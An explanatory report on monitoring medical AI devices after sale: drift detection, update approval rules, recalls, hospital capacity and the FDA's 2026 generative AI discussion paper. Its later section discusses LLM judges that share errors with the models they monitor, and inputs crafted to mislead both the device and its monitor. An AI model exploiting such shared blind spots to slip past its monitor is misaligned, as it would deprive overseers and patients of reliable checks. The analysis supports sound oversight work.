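A shift in a model's inputs does not always reduce its accuracy. Suppose a hospital opens a ward for older people, and the share of patients over 75 doubles. With enough patients, a test for changes in age will raise an alarm. But if the model detects 90% of cases in both older and younger patients, its sensitivity is still 90%. Dolin and colleagues call this covariate shift, meaning that the mix of inputs changes but the link between inputs and disease does not.

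Accuracy can also fall while the inputs look the same. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* describes a model that learned to predict death from COVID-19 before vaccines were available. Once patients were vaccinated, it would dangerously overestimate their risk, even if their ages and scans looked much the same. Dolin and colleagues call this concept drift.

Tracking a locked model's outputs doesn't solve this problem. The outputs depend only on the inputs, so if the inputs have the same distribution as before, the outputs will too. Only data on patient outcomes can reveal the change.

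How quickly a monitor detects failure also depends on which accuracy measure it uses. Chakraborty (2026), in *Beyond P-Values*, simulates a model over 12 months as the disease becomes more or less common. The model's ability to rank patients by risk stays almost constant, but the average gap between predicted and actual risks grows from 2 to 12 percentage points. A hospital that used the model only to decide whom to see first might not be affected, but one that treated everyone above a 20% predicted risk would treat the wrong number of patients. This toy example shows why a monitoring plan should use a measure that matches how doctors use the output.

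*TRIAGE* recommends tracking inputs, predicted risks and the model's confidence when diagnoses are late, and periodically checking accuracy on newly collected patients. This combination seems sensible because the manufacturer can use a shift in the inputs to decide where to collect diagnoses first, and the periodic checks can detect changes that don't affect the inputs.

### Detectors tested on clinical data

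Recent experiments suggest that monitors can detect some changes quickly without using diagnoses but miss others. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, tested a detector on the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. The monitored model predicts whether a patient will die in hospital within two weeks. The detector runs patients' data through a classifier and tests whether the outputs differ from those for an earlier reference group. It tracks changes over time using a rolling 14-day window.

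The researchers found no shift when they compared the whole pandemic period with earlier years, but using the 14-day window, they detected one in April 2020, during the first wave of COVID-19. A long comparison period can hide a brief change, although a short window contains fewer patients and gives noisier results. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* also found that detection depends heavily on sample size, in this case with chest X-rays.

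In Toronto, the detector found no shift when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive test for troponin, a marker of heart damage. It did find shifts at another hospital when doctors changed how often they ordered two other blood tests. Those shifts coincided with lower accuracy in several patient groups, including those with respiratory disease, for whom the model's AUROC fell by 0.12. The AUROC is the chance that the model gives a higher risk score to a patient who dies than to one who survives. Since 0.5 is no better than guessing, a drop of 0.12 is large.

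*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer method that tries to raise an alarm only when a shift is likely to be harmful. The method trains a model whose final layer can take many slightly different forms, all of which fit the training data. Before deployment, it measures how much these versions disagree with the main model on familiar patients. During use, the monitor measures disagreement on each new batch and raises an alarm if it exceeds, say, 95% of the earlier values. The versions should agree with the main model about a new patient group that it handles well and disagree about one that it doesn't.

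The researchers tested the method on datasets including heart disease records from different hospitals, lymph node slides and hospital mortality data. They report few false alarms when a shift was harmless, and detection rates competitive with existing methods when it was harmful. Their mathematical guarantee depends on assumptions about how the data change. The method can miss concept drift, because if the patients look the same, the versions will disagree no more than before. The 5% false-alarm rate applies to each batch separately, so with 52 independent weekly batches, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be about 93%. A manufacturer would therefore need to combine the method with a sequential test.

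Fixed thresholds can cause false alarms even when the manufacturer has every diagnosis. *ReclAIm* (Tzanis and Klontzas, 2025) describes a system of AI agents that checks medical imaging models and retrains any whose performance falls by more than 5% on at least one measure. The system flagged eight of 18 models. Six of those alarms came from four of the five datasets, in which the researchers had split the images at random, so there was no change over time to detect.

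Chance probably explains some of these alarms. With 69 cases and a true sensitivity of 90%, the measured sensitivity will be more than five points too low about 8% of the time, and a system that checks many measures is more likely to make such an error at least once. A COVID-19 model's sensitivity for one class fell much further, from 92% to 18%. Chance is unlikely to cause so large a drop across hundreds of independent images, but the dataset's 4,173 images came from only 210 patients, and the system treats images from the same patient as independent.

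The fifth dataset was a fairer test because the researchers split its chest X-rays by date. The system flagged two models on this dataset. The worse model's sensitivity for one class had fallen by 41% in relative terms, and retraining brought it back to within about 2% of its original value.

Stanford University's HAI institute describes a runtime monitor for software that detects brain bleeds. The monitor compares the software's answer with those of five independent models and, if they disagree, flags the scan while the radiologist is still reading it. Like the ensembles described earlier, it measures agreement, not accuracy.

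### Slow decline through successive updates

Updates can reduce accuracy too gradually for any single test to detect. This is called "bio-creep", and FDA guidance is meant to prevent it. The simulations in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* show how much the choice of comparison matters. In one simulation, the developer repeatedly proposes slightly worse models, while in the other, the models improve at first and then alternately worsen and improve. An update may lose up to five points on one measure if it improves on another.

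| Rule for accepting an update | Final sensitivity, worsening updates (original 79%) | Final sensitivity, mixed updates (original 70%) |
|---|---|---|
| Compare with the latest version only | 72% | 80% |
| Compare with the original only | 78% | 75% |
| Compare with every earlier accepted version, and limit total errors | 78% | 80% |

Comparing each new version only with the latest one let small losses add up. A weak original is easy to beat, so comparing only with the original let the model lose much of what it had gained. These results support the FDA's advice to compare each new version with both. The strictest rule did well in both simulations but poorly in another, where changing conditions kept altering which model was better.

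Developers who reuse the same test patients also risk gradually fitting their models to that test set. Existing corrections for this treat every update as a separate attempt, which is too strict when successive versions are very similar. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022), written with FDA scientists, develops a less conservative correction.

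In simulations from the sepsis paper, Feng and colleagues found that retraining also delayed the median alarm by 80 patients after a large change. After a small change, the monitor raised an alarm in fewer than half of the runs, often because retraining had already corrected the model. A missing alarm can therefore be a good sign, but only if the manufacturer uses different patients for retraining and monitoring. Otherwise the monitor tests the model on data the model has already learned from.

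Monitoring programmes, like updates, need a fixed baseline so that gradual losses don't go unnoticed. If sensitivity falls by one point a quarter, comparing each quarter with the last may never raise an alarm, but comparing each quarter with the figure at authorisation will show a 10-point loss after two and a half years.

### What a regulator could accept as proof

A regulator could reasonably ask a manufacturer how large a decline its monitoring can detect, how likely it is to detect a decline of that size, and how often it will raise a false alarm over a fixed period such as a year. A false-alarm rate for each test is not enough, because the total also depends on how many tests the manufacturer runs. The manufacturer should give separate figures for important subgroups, even if they show that a 10-point decline in one group would take two years to detect.

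The manufacturer should also state the delay from the start of the decline to the alarm, including the wait for diagnoses. It could estimate this delay by inserting declines into old hospital data. The test should cover both gradual and sudden declines, concept drift, and doctors who change how they respond to the model. In the readmission study, Feng and colleagues recommend choosing a range of test scenarios with the system's intended users and giving users documentation of how the monitor performs. Tests on the device alone can measure a dose limiter's catch rate, but the monitor's delay also depends on how many patients each hospital sees and how quickly it confirms their diagnoses.

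The evidence should also include a plan for responding to alarms. Suppose the manufacturer in the 99-day example takes another 60 days to correct the model. The extra missed cases rise from about ten to about 16 if hospitals keep using the model during that time, but stay at about ten if they return to their previous procedure on the day of the alarm. The plan should state who will investigate, by when, and what hospitals should do in the meantime.

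A regulator could give more limited credit to a monitor that doesn't use diagnoses. It could treat the monitor's alarms as a reason to collect diagnoses sooner, if the manufacturer has tested the monitor on both harmful and harmless shifts. It should not accept the absence of alarms from an input monitor as proof that accuracy is unchanged. If the expected detection delay is longer than patients can safely wait, as it may be for a rare disease or a small subgroup, the manufacturer should have to control the risk in another way.

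## Who monitors medical AI in practice, and what has been found?

In the United States, manufacturers, hospitals, registries and the FDA share responsibility for monitoring medical AI, but none of them can routinely see how accurate a device is nationwide. Manufacturers have most of the legal duties, but hospitals hold the diagnoses that would reveal an error. The published evidence is mostly recalls and incident reports, which reveal sudden faults much better than a gradual loss of accuracy.

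### What each party can see and must do

| | What it can see | What it usually lacks | Its main duties in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Complaints, and device logs if hospitals share them | Patients' later diagnoses | Handle complaints and report serious problems; track accuracy if a special control, approval condition or authorised change plan requires it |
| Hospital | Its own patients' outcomes, and how staff use the device | The model's design, and results elsewhere | Report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused |
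| Registry | Results from many hospitals | Data from hospitals that don't take part | Usually none specific to AI |
| FDA | Submissions, incident reports and recalls | Routine data on accuracy | Review devices and enforce manufacturers' duties |

Hospitals have a narrower reporting duty than manufacturers, which must also report certain malfunctions that could cause serious harm if they happened again. Hospitals may choose whether to report a malfunction that hurt nobody.

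Suppose software misses a small lung tumour, and another hospital finds it a year later. The manufacturer will learn of the error only if someone looks up the old scan, checks what the software reported and decides that the miss is worth a complaint. None of these steps is automatic. ECRI, the US healthcare safety nonprofit, warns that there is no "centralized, healthcare-specific mechanism" for tracking how often AI tools produce wrong outputs or how often those outputs reach patients.

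### How many devices there are to watch

The FDA's list of AI devices had 1,614 entries after its update of 4 September 2026. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) breaks that version down by year, with 235 devices authorised in 2024, 335 in 2025 and 181 in the first half of 2026. About three-quarters of the 2026 devices are in radiology.

Each entry on the list is an authorisation, so a product can appear more than once, and the total doesn't show how many devices are in use or how many hospitals have bought them. The FDA also adds older devices in later versions. MedTech Dive counted 331 authorisations for 2025 in the March 2026 version, four fewer than in the September version.

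The FDA cautions that its list of AI-enabled devices is not comprehensive. It finds entries by searching public summaries for AI-related terms and by checking product codes. This method could miss an adaptive device such as the iLet insulin controller, whose clearance file contains no mention of AI.

### The 9% figure

Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found a post-deployment surveillance plan for only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA. The figure appears to come from a 2024 paper by Vijaytha Muralidharan and colleagues, *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices*. The paper examined public FDA documents for 692 devices authorised between 1995 and 2023, and found that about 9% reported a prospective study for surveillance after sale.

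The 9% is best read as a measure of what manufacturers disclosed, which is narrower than the usual retelling. A manufacturer can have a surveillance plan without running a prospective study, and it can have either one without mentioning it in a public summary, so the true share with some kind of plan was probably higher. The figure is also old. The list has since more than doubled in length, and the period studied ended before the FDA issued its 2025 draft guidance on monitoring or attached a monitoring requirement to the sepsis score described earlier.

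Newer counts mostly measure something else. IntuitionLabs reports that 30 of 295 AI devices cleared in 2025, or 10.2%, had a predetermined change control plan, which may or may not include much monitoring. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials and publications linked to devices authorised by 5 December 2025:

| Evidence found | Devices | Share of 1,357 |
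|---|---|---|
| Registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Posted trial results | 12 | 0.9% |
| Peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| Evaluation of outcomes such as death, illness or readmission | 3 | 0.2% |

The low numbers are a problem for anyone who wants to monitor these devices. A hospital that measures 84% sensitivity needs a trustworthy earlier figure to know whether the device has declined or was always that poor. However, the search could not find monitoring that hospitals or manufacturers did not publish, and software that only outlines an organ may not need a trial that measures deaths.

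### An offer to monitor more in return for less review

In September 2026 the FDA turned down a proposal that would have given manufacturers a strong reason to monitor. The Taiwanese news report *美FDA最終令生效 放射科AI軟體上市前仍須嚴格審批* (康, 2026) describes a petition from the Australian company Harrison.ai for a partial exemption from 510(k) review. The exemption would have covered several kinds of radiology AI, including software that helps detect cancer and software that alerts doctors to urgent findings. A manufacturer that already had a related device on the market could have skipped or shortened the review. In exchange, it would have kept monitoring its product after sale, published information about it and trained users.

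The FDA concluded that neither the petition nor the public comments had shown that review before sale was unnecessary. The decision limits what manufacturers can gain from monitoring. Under the skin cancer order, data collected after sale can supply part of the evidence for a device, but the FDA still reviews the device before sale. The FDA rejected Harrison.ai's proposal to let monitoring and a good record replace that review.

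The refusal is easier to understand given how little anyone can check about how these devices perform. If manufacturers had to publish each device's accuracy every quarter, the FDA could judge whether a company's past monitoring had worked. Without such data, it would have had to rely on the company's own account.

### Recalls and incident reports

The main figures on recalls come from two 2025 studies in *JAMA Health Forum*. John Lin and colleagues examined 691 devices that the FDA had cleared by 2023. Manufacturers had recalled 40 of them (5.8%), a total of 113 times, mostly because of software problems. Branden Lee and colleagues examined 950 devices authorised by late 2024 and linked 60 of them (6.3%) to 182 recalls. Errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common cause.

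The two samples overlap heavily, so the second result does not independently confirm the first. The low percentages also do not show that the other devices work well. Many were new, so problems had had little time to appear, and a manufacturer recalls a device only after someone notices a problem. In the US, a recall can also be a correction, such as a software patch, that leaves the device in the hospital. A company that monitors its devices carefully could therefore have more recalls than one that does not monitor them.

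Lee and colleagues also found that about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Faults that appear this early were more likely present from the start than caused by drift. This fits how recalls begin, because a wrong measurement or a crash is easier to notice than a few extra missed tumours.

Incident reports are even more uneven. Lin and colleagues found 489 reports, concerning 36 of the 691 devices. Of the reports, 458 were of malfunctions, 30 of injuries and one of a death. The other 655 devices had no reports, though some of them surely made errors that affected patients, because no diagnostic model is right every time.

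Even when someone files a report, it may not show whether the AI was at fault. In a 2024 study, Jessica Handley and colleagues reviewed 429 safety reports about AI devices. They judged that 108 (25%) could be related to the AI, but 148 (34%) contained too little information to tell. A nurse who reports that a monitor gave a wrong reading usually can't know whether the cause was the sensor, the model or the way the two were connected.

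### Can the reporting system record a gradual decline?

A decline in a device's performance can sometimes count as a malfunction under US rules, which define a malfunction as a failure to meet performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended. If a manufacturer specified 90% sensitivity and the device now achieves 84%, the device arguably meets that definition, although no single missed case reveals the decline.

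Reports to the FDA would be a weak signal that a device's sensitivity had declined. Suppose hospitals use a device on 100,000 scans a year, 1,000 of which show the disease. If its sensitivity falls from 90% to 84%, it misses 160 cases a year instead of 100. If staff report one miss in 50, the FDA receives about three reports a year instead of two, a difference that could easily be chance.

Better reporting would only partly help. If staff reported half of all misses, the total would rise from 50 to 80, a large enough increase to notice. But the total would rise by the same amount if the device stayed at 90% and hospitals used it on 60% more scans. The reports don't include the number of scans, so a reviewer would have to get it from the manufacturer before drawing any conclusion.

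*CDRH New* (2026), the FDA's log of device announcements, records an update on 21 August 2026 to the agency's codes for classifying adverse events. Good codes make similar reports easier to find, but they can't reveal cases that nobody reported.

ECRI's own network has the same limitation, because staff can only report incidents they notice. Health Data Management reports that ECRI has extended its existing system for reporting device problems to AI and has begun receiving reports.

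### A sepsis alert at the University of Michigan

Hospitals sometimes catch a model that is going wrong. A well-documented case involves a sepsis alert from Epic, a US maker of electronic health records. The alert had not gone through FDA review, so the manufacturer's duties described above did not apply, and hospitals had to evaluate it themselves.

Andrew Wong and colleagues compared how often the alert went off at 24 US hospitals in the three weeks before and the three weeks after their first COVID-19 patients arrived in spring 2020. Daily alerts rose by 43%, even though the hospitals had fewer patients than usual, and the share of patients who triggered an alert rose from 9% to 21%. The University of Michigan's hospital turned the alerts off in April 2020, within weeks of its first cases.

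Counting alerts was quick, but a monitor that tracks only outputs can't show that a model has become less accurate. COVID-19 can cause sepsis, so some of the extra alerts may have been correct. The hospital acted because its staff could not cope with the number of alerts, which is a good reason to switch off a device even when its accuracy is unknown.

Measuring accuracy took much longer. In a separate study, Wong and colleagues checked Epic's sepsis model against 38,455 stays at the same hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. At the usual threshold, the model identified only 33% of patients who developed sepsis, while flagging 18% of all patients. About one in eight flagged patients had sepsis. The results were published in June 2021, some 20 months after the last of those stays. Epic later revised the model and recommended that hospitals train it on their own data before using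 it.

The second study found that the model was much less accurate at Michigan than Epic's own figures had implied. The data came from before the pandemic, and nothing in them suggests that accuracy had declined, so this was a different kind of failure from the one in the first study. A monitor that only detects change would have missed it, because the poor early results would have been its baseline. A hospital therefore needs to measure a new device's accuracy on its own patients before it begins to look for drift.

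Michigan is also an unusual hospital, with researchers who could design and publish such a study. The Toronto and San Francisco experiments described earlier came from research teams too, and both applied their monitors to old records, so they changed no patient's care. These cases show that a hospital can find a failing model, but not how often ordinary hospitals do.

### Registries, the AI Airlock and the ECRI contract

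A registry can combine data from hospitals that are each too small to detect a decline in performance. The American College of Radiology runs one for imaging, called Assess-AI, which compares AI results with radiologists' reports. This takes little extra work because radiologists write the reports anyway. But a radiologist who has seen the software's answer may be swayed by it, so the two can agree and both be wrong. Comparing the software's results with later biopsies would be a stronger test, but it would be slower and possible only for patients who have a biopsy.

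In 2024 the UK's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, launched AI Airlock, a programme to work through regulatory problems with companies. The first round included the Federated AI Monitoring Service from the company Newton's Tree, which checks other manufacturers' AI products inside hospitals for signs of drift. An outside company can monitor several products at once and has no stake in whether any of them looks good. But it can't retrain a failing model, so it depends on the manufacturer to fix the problem and on the hospital to stop using the device in the meantime. The first round covered only a handful of products, which was enough to expose gaps in responsibility but far too few to establish how often such a service catches a real failure.

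The FDA contract that ECRI announced on 3 December 2026 could produce the first independent figures from many US hospitals, but the scale of the work is unclear. ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, spoke only of helping to develop a way to evaluate devices. Yesil (2026), in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, a post on a medical AI blog, describes something bigger:

- a nationwide surveillance system, under a contract from the FDA's device centre;
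- an advisory group of US hospitals, with recruitment until March 2027;
- analysis of 12 months of data from devices in use;
- public dashboards and independent evaluation reports.

If these details are right, 12 months could be long enough for common conditions. The hospital in the earlier example sees 100 patients a day, 1% of whom have the disease, so it would see about 365 cases in a year. That is more than enough to detect a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%, but detecting a fall to 87% takes 670 cases. Two such hospitals would together see about 730 cases, enough to detect the smaller fall. About 73 of those cases would be in a group that makes up a tenth of patients, just enough to detect a fall to 80% in that group.

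This assumes the hospitals can supply a confirmed diagnosis for every patient, which they can't do within 12 months for slow-growing cancers. The dashboards will be most useful if they show each device's results by site and software version, because a hospital could not tell from a national average whether its own copy is working.

### Can hospitals do this work?

Many hospitals lack the staff and data systems to monitor AI. The American Hospital Association raised this problem in a letter to the FDA (AHA, 2025) on behalf of nearly 5,000 member hospitals and other healthcare organisations. According to 24x7, a trade magazine for hospital equipment managers, the association asked the agency to focus on higher-risk devices, fit any new requirements into existing rules, and address shortages of infrastructure and resources.

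The objection is serious. Suppose a hospital uses 20 AI tools and has a radiologist check 500 scans for each of them every quarter, at five minutes a scan. That takes about 830 hours a quarter, the work of nearly two full-time radiologists. If 1% of patients have the disease, each set of 500 scans contains about five cases, too few to tell 90% sensitivity from 80%.

Pooling results across hospitals largely solves the problem of how much time checking takes. If 100 hospitals using the same tool each checked 100 scans, together they would collect about 100 cases, and each would spend around eight hours on that tool. But pooled figures can hide a failure at a single site, and this risk may be greatest for a small rural hospital whose patients differ from those in the training data.

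One argument for having manufacturers do the monitoring is that they sell the device, can spread the cost over every customer, and know which version each hospital runs. But they need hospitals to send them diagnoses, and they have a financial reason not to look hard for problems. A sensible division would have manufacturers pay for the analysis, hospitals supply outcomes in a standard format, and a registry or another independent body check the results. Hospitals could write the manufacturers' and hospitals' duties into purchase contracts without waiting for a new rule, although a large hospital group has far more bargaining power than a single clinic.

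Automation may reduce the work further. Healthcare IT News' *HHS to fund AI-enabled medical device maintenance tools* describes PRECISE-AI, a US government programme to develop tools that help monitor and maintain AI devices automatically. FDA's *Methods and Tools for Effective Postmarket Monitoring* covers the agency's research on detecting changes in inputs, monitoring outputs and finding the causes of changes in performance. Such tools can do the counting and statistics, but they won't remove the wait for diagnoses.

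The hospital association suggests concentrating monitoring on higher-risk devices, which would save the most effort. But "higher-risk" could come to mean only devices that can kill quickly, such as insulin controllers, whose errors often show up within hours anyway. A cancer detector whose errors go unnoticed for two years may need monitoring more.

Some of the steps hospitals need to take cost little. Schabacker urged buyers to decide, before they start using a device, how they will detect failures and who has the authority to take it offline. Schabacker also doubted that a required human check protects patients if nobody knows how often it works. A clinician who glances at an X-ray after the software has read it may catch most serious errors or almost none, and the hospital can find out only by auditing a sample of cases.

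Health Data Management divides the authority to intervene into three decisions: overriding the device for one patient, suspending it across a unit, and judging when it is safe to turn back on. Whoever is treating the patient must be able to make the first decision, while the other two can wait briefly for a manager. At Michigan, the hospital could switch the alerts off itself, so it was able to act within weeks, more than a year before the accuracy study was published.

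## What changes when a device is built on generative AI?

Generative AI makes a medical device harder to test before sale and harder to monitor afterwards. It produces text, speech or images instead of a score, so there is often no single correct answer to check against, and the same question can get different answers. Many of these devices also run on a foundation model, a general-purpose model that another company built and can change or withdraw. In August 2026 the FDA asked whether stronger monitoring could make up for weaker evidence before sale. It has not yet settled the question, so the ordinary device rules still apply.

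### Answers that vary and have no answer key

When an app answers patients' questions about their medicines, a clinician has to judge whether an answer is right, because no biopsy or blood test can show it. For such outputs, the FDA has suggested comparing the device with the consensus of a clinician panel or with "a median clinician in practice", according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Digital Health Insights points out that it is unclear how an "average clinician" standard would fit with legal liability for harm.

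This kind of judging takes a lot of time. If harmful answers doubled from 0.5% to 1% of conversations, a clinician would need to review about 1,600 conversations to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, according to the sample-size formula used earlier for sensitivity. At five minutes each, that is about 130 hours, assuming the clinician recognises every harmful answer.

Because a generative model's answers can vary between runs, testing each question only once can also hide how a device fails. Suppose one device always fails on the same 20 questions out of 1,000, while another has a 1 in 50 chance of failing on any question. Both will score about 98% on a test that asks each question once, but asking each question 20 times would show the difference. The first manufacturer can then block the topics on which its device fails, but the second needs a check on every answer, because no list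 of topics would cover the errors. A model that picks its words partly at random also falls outside the FDA's 2019 definition of a locked algorithm, even if nobody changes the model.

### The FDA's two axes

The FDA published its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, on 18 August 2026 under docket FDA-2026-N-7874. According to the agency's page for the paper, it is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change in policy. The page also leaves open whether the FDA has the legal power to do what the paper describes.

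The first axis is how independently a device acts. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists four levels: information that does not direct the user, information that directs an action, action under a clinician's supervision, and fully autonomous action. A cardiovascular risk score belongs at the first level and a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care at the second.

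The second axis is how much harm could result from relying on a wrong output. Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks lower on this axis than starting orders for a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke, even if the software acts with the same independence in both cases.

The FDA would judge an output by what it does, regardless of its wording. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), another law firm's summary, adding "talk to your doctor" may not make advice less directive, and a conversation can drift from information to instructions. The FDA is also considering whether tools for patients carry more risk, because patients may not recognise a wrong answer.

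Here is how two hypothetical devices might fit. The last two rows are illustrations, not FDA proposals.

| | Patient information app | System that starts stroke orders |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Non-directive at first, but action-directing once it tells a user whether to seek care | Supervised if a doctor must approve each order, autonomous if not |
| Consequence of an error | Limited for an itchy rash, severe for chest pain | Severe |
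| Possible runtime monitor | Detect emergency symptoms and switch to fixed advice | Check each order against fixed rules on dose and bleeding risk, and hold it if a rule fails |
| Possible performance monitoring | Review random conversations, and follow up some users whom the app told to stay at home | Compare orders with final diagnoses and bleeding events, and track how often doctors reject orders |

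The app acts less independently but is probably harder to monitor. A hospital's records will show what happened to the stroke patient, but the app's manufacturer may never learn that a user with chest pain stayed at home and had a heart attack. Counting only missed emergencies would also favor an app that sends everyone to hospital, and the FDA treats unnecessary referrals as a harm too.

The axes don't yet determine what a manufacturer must do. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA has not specified what scrutiny it would expect in each region of the grid or how the grid relates to the three legal device classes.

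### What the FDA asks about monitoring

The FDA describes three ways a manufacturer could monitor a device after sale: periodically repeating the premarket benchmark tests against preset thresholds, having independent clinicians review samples of real inputs and outputs, or looking for drift in patients, data or the underlying model. All three are performance monitoring, and each misses different problems. Repeating a benchmark can show that the device has changed, but not that its users have started asking different questions. Clinicians reading real conversations can notice this, but they will see only a small share of those conversations.

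The FDA discusses safeguards during use mainly as behaviour to test before sale. Its proposed benchmarks would check whether a device stays within its scope when users try to manipulate it, indicates when it is uncertain, and detects when a patient needs urgent care. For agentic systems, which plan and carry out several steps themselves, the benchmarks would also cover human checkpoints before irreversible actions. Refusing too many legitimate requests would count as a failure. The FDA treats guardrails as among the parts that can change after sale, so loosening one could be a reason to repeat the tests.

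The paper contains 26 numbered questions. Those in the table bear most directly on monitoring and updates.

| Question | What the FDA asks | What applies now |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | Could stronger monitoring justify accepting more uncertainty before sale? | The manufacturer must satisfy the requirements of its route to market |
| 20 | Could "machine-based supervisory agents" do some of the monitoring? | Under ISO 14971, a manufacturer must verify any monitor it uses as a risk control |
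| 22 | Which changes could a manufacturer handle within its own quality system? | Significant changes need a new submission unless an authorised change control plan covers them |
| 24 | How should manufacturers detect and assess changes to an outside model? | The device manufacturer is responsible for the finished device |
| 25 | What would make a voluntary file from the model's supplier useful? | The FDA has a master file programme, but no specific scheme for foundation models |

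Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, identifies a gap in the current quality rules. They require verification after release when the manufacturer changes the design, but a generative device's performance may drift without a distinct design change. Lenz thinks the monitoring ideas may require new legal powers.

### When the supplier changes the model

A manufacturer that uses another company's foundation model may not know how the supplier trained it or when the supplier alters it. In 2024 Innolitics proposed rerunning a fixed test every night to catch unannounced changes. If the test has 500 questions and the device normally answers 95% correctly, it will usually get between about 465 and 485 right, assuming errors are random. A drop to 90% would almost certainly show on the first night, while a drop to 94% would take about a week of pooled results to detect.

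Testing the model on a set of questions is much faster than waiting for diagnoses, but it covers only those questions. An update could raise the average score and still make the device worse at advising pregnant patients if the test has few questions about them. Patients may also have used the changed model for a day before anyone sees the result.

A manufacturer needs a contract to prevent its supplier from changing the model without notice. Hall Render advises companies to review their suppliers' terms on versions, update notices, audit rights and contingency plans. The safest arrangement would keep the device on one fixed version until the manufacturer has tested the next. But if the supplier then retires the old version, the manufacturer can't roll back to it. It would need a fallback that doesn't use that model, such as a fixed set of questions or a referral to a nurse.

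A predetermined change control plan could cover some supplier updates, but the manufacturer would have to describe them before the supplier had decided what to change. The plan could instead allow any new version that passes the agreed tests. In its existing guidance, the FDA favours a small number of specific changes, so it is uncertain whether reviewers would accept a plan that broad. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the options under discussion range from recording a change in the manufacturer's own files to obtaining FDA authorisation first.

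The FDA also suggests a Foundation Model Device Master File. A supplier would give the agency confidential information about its model, such as known failure modes, training data sources and commitments to announce updates. Device manufacturers could then refer to the file with permission. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive, compares this to a drug-capsule maker showing its recipe to the FDA but not to its customers. The file would not authorise the model for medical use. It would be voluntary, and the FDA acknowledges that suppliers have "limited incentive to disclose".

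### When one language model checks another

Using a second language model to review answers would save most of those 130 hours. The second model could also work as a runtime monitor by checking each answer before the patient sees it. But both models may make the same mistakes, as with the dose limiter and dosing model that shared a faulty sensor.

Suppose a device gives 1,000 harmful answers per million conversations, and the second model catches 90% of them, leaving 100. Now suppose that 400 of the harmful answers come from an outdated treatment guideline that both models learned. If the second model catches only 10% of those, and still 90% of the other 600, the total is more than four times as high:

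(400 × 0.9) + (600 × 0.1) = 420 harmful answers per million conversations

A device's model and the model that monitors it can make the same errors because they are built on the same foundation model or were trained on the same medical texts. Both may also use the same wrong entry in a patient's record, and a message written to cause an error in one may cause an error in both. If one supplier provides both models, a single update could make both worse at the same time.

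The FDA recognises that manufacturers would have to evaluate supervisory agents too. For premarket benchmarks, it wants whoever judges the answers to be independent of the manufacturer and the model developer, and says this "would still be applicable when the expert adjudicator is itself an LLM". This independence addresses conflicts of interest, but two models from unrelated companies can still make the same mistake.

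A manufacturer therefore needs to measure how many harmful answers the second model, the judge, catches, not just how often it agrees with clinicians. Innolitics' own 2024 proposal had engineers and radiologists audit the judge against acceptance rates above 95%, with another leading model also checking it. But if 2% of answers are harmful, a judge that approves everything agrees with clinicians 98% of the time. A better test would insert several hundred known harmful answers, including some based on outdated guidance, and count how many the judge catches. Adding a third model helps little if it was trained on the same texts.

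Different kinds of checks are less likely to fail together. A fixed rule can compare a suggested dose with the pharmacy's record instead of the patient's account. Clinicians can read a random sample that includes conversations the second model approved. The second model can still help them choose which other conversations to read first.

### Has the FDA authorised a generative AI device?

After the discussion paper came out, a spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised a generative AI-enabled device. But the FDA had cleared UpDoc, a diabetes app, in December 2025. Its maker bills it as the first FDA-cleared medical software to use "patient-facing large language models", according to the law firm Steptoe.

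The disagreement seems to be about what counts as the device. UpDoc gives adults with type 2 diabetes instructions for adjusting their insulin. A language model handles the conversation, while a fixed algorithm calculates the dose from settings that the clinician chooses. UpDoc is a generative device if the FDA counts any cleared product that contains a language model, but not if it looks only at the function that sets the dose. The agency has not explained which test it used.

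A fixed algorithm calculates the dose, which keeps the most dangerous task away from the language model, but some risks remain. Patients can report their glucose by voice or text, according to the FDA's decision summary. If the software recorded 240 when a patient said 140, the algorithm could correctly calculate a dose for the wrong number. Reading the number back to the patient, or taking it directly from a connected glucose meter, would guard against this.

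It is unclear whether the FDA required any monitoring of UpDoc's language model. The 510(k) route doesn't normally call for a monitoring plan, and the FDA cleared the app under an existing class II device type for calculators. The clearance letter includes a predetermined change control plan, but that alone doesn't show what UpDoc has to measure.

Other generative products are in development or outside the usual review. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA has granted breakthrough designation to tools that draft chest X-ray reports. This status offers companies closer contact with the agency but doesn't permit them to sell the product. An FDA pilot called TEMPO exempts participating companies from premarket authorisation while they collect real-world data. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent. TEMPO is the closest the FDA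 has come to the exchange in question 18, but it applies only to selected companies.

### What the comments dispute

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Some of the views below appeared in interviews and on company websites.

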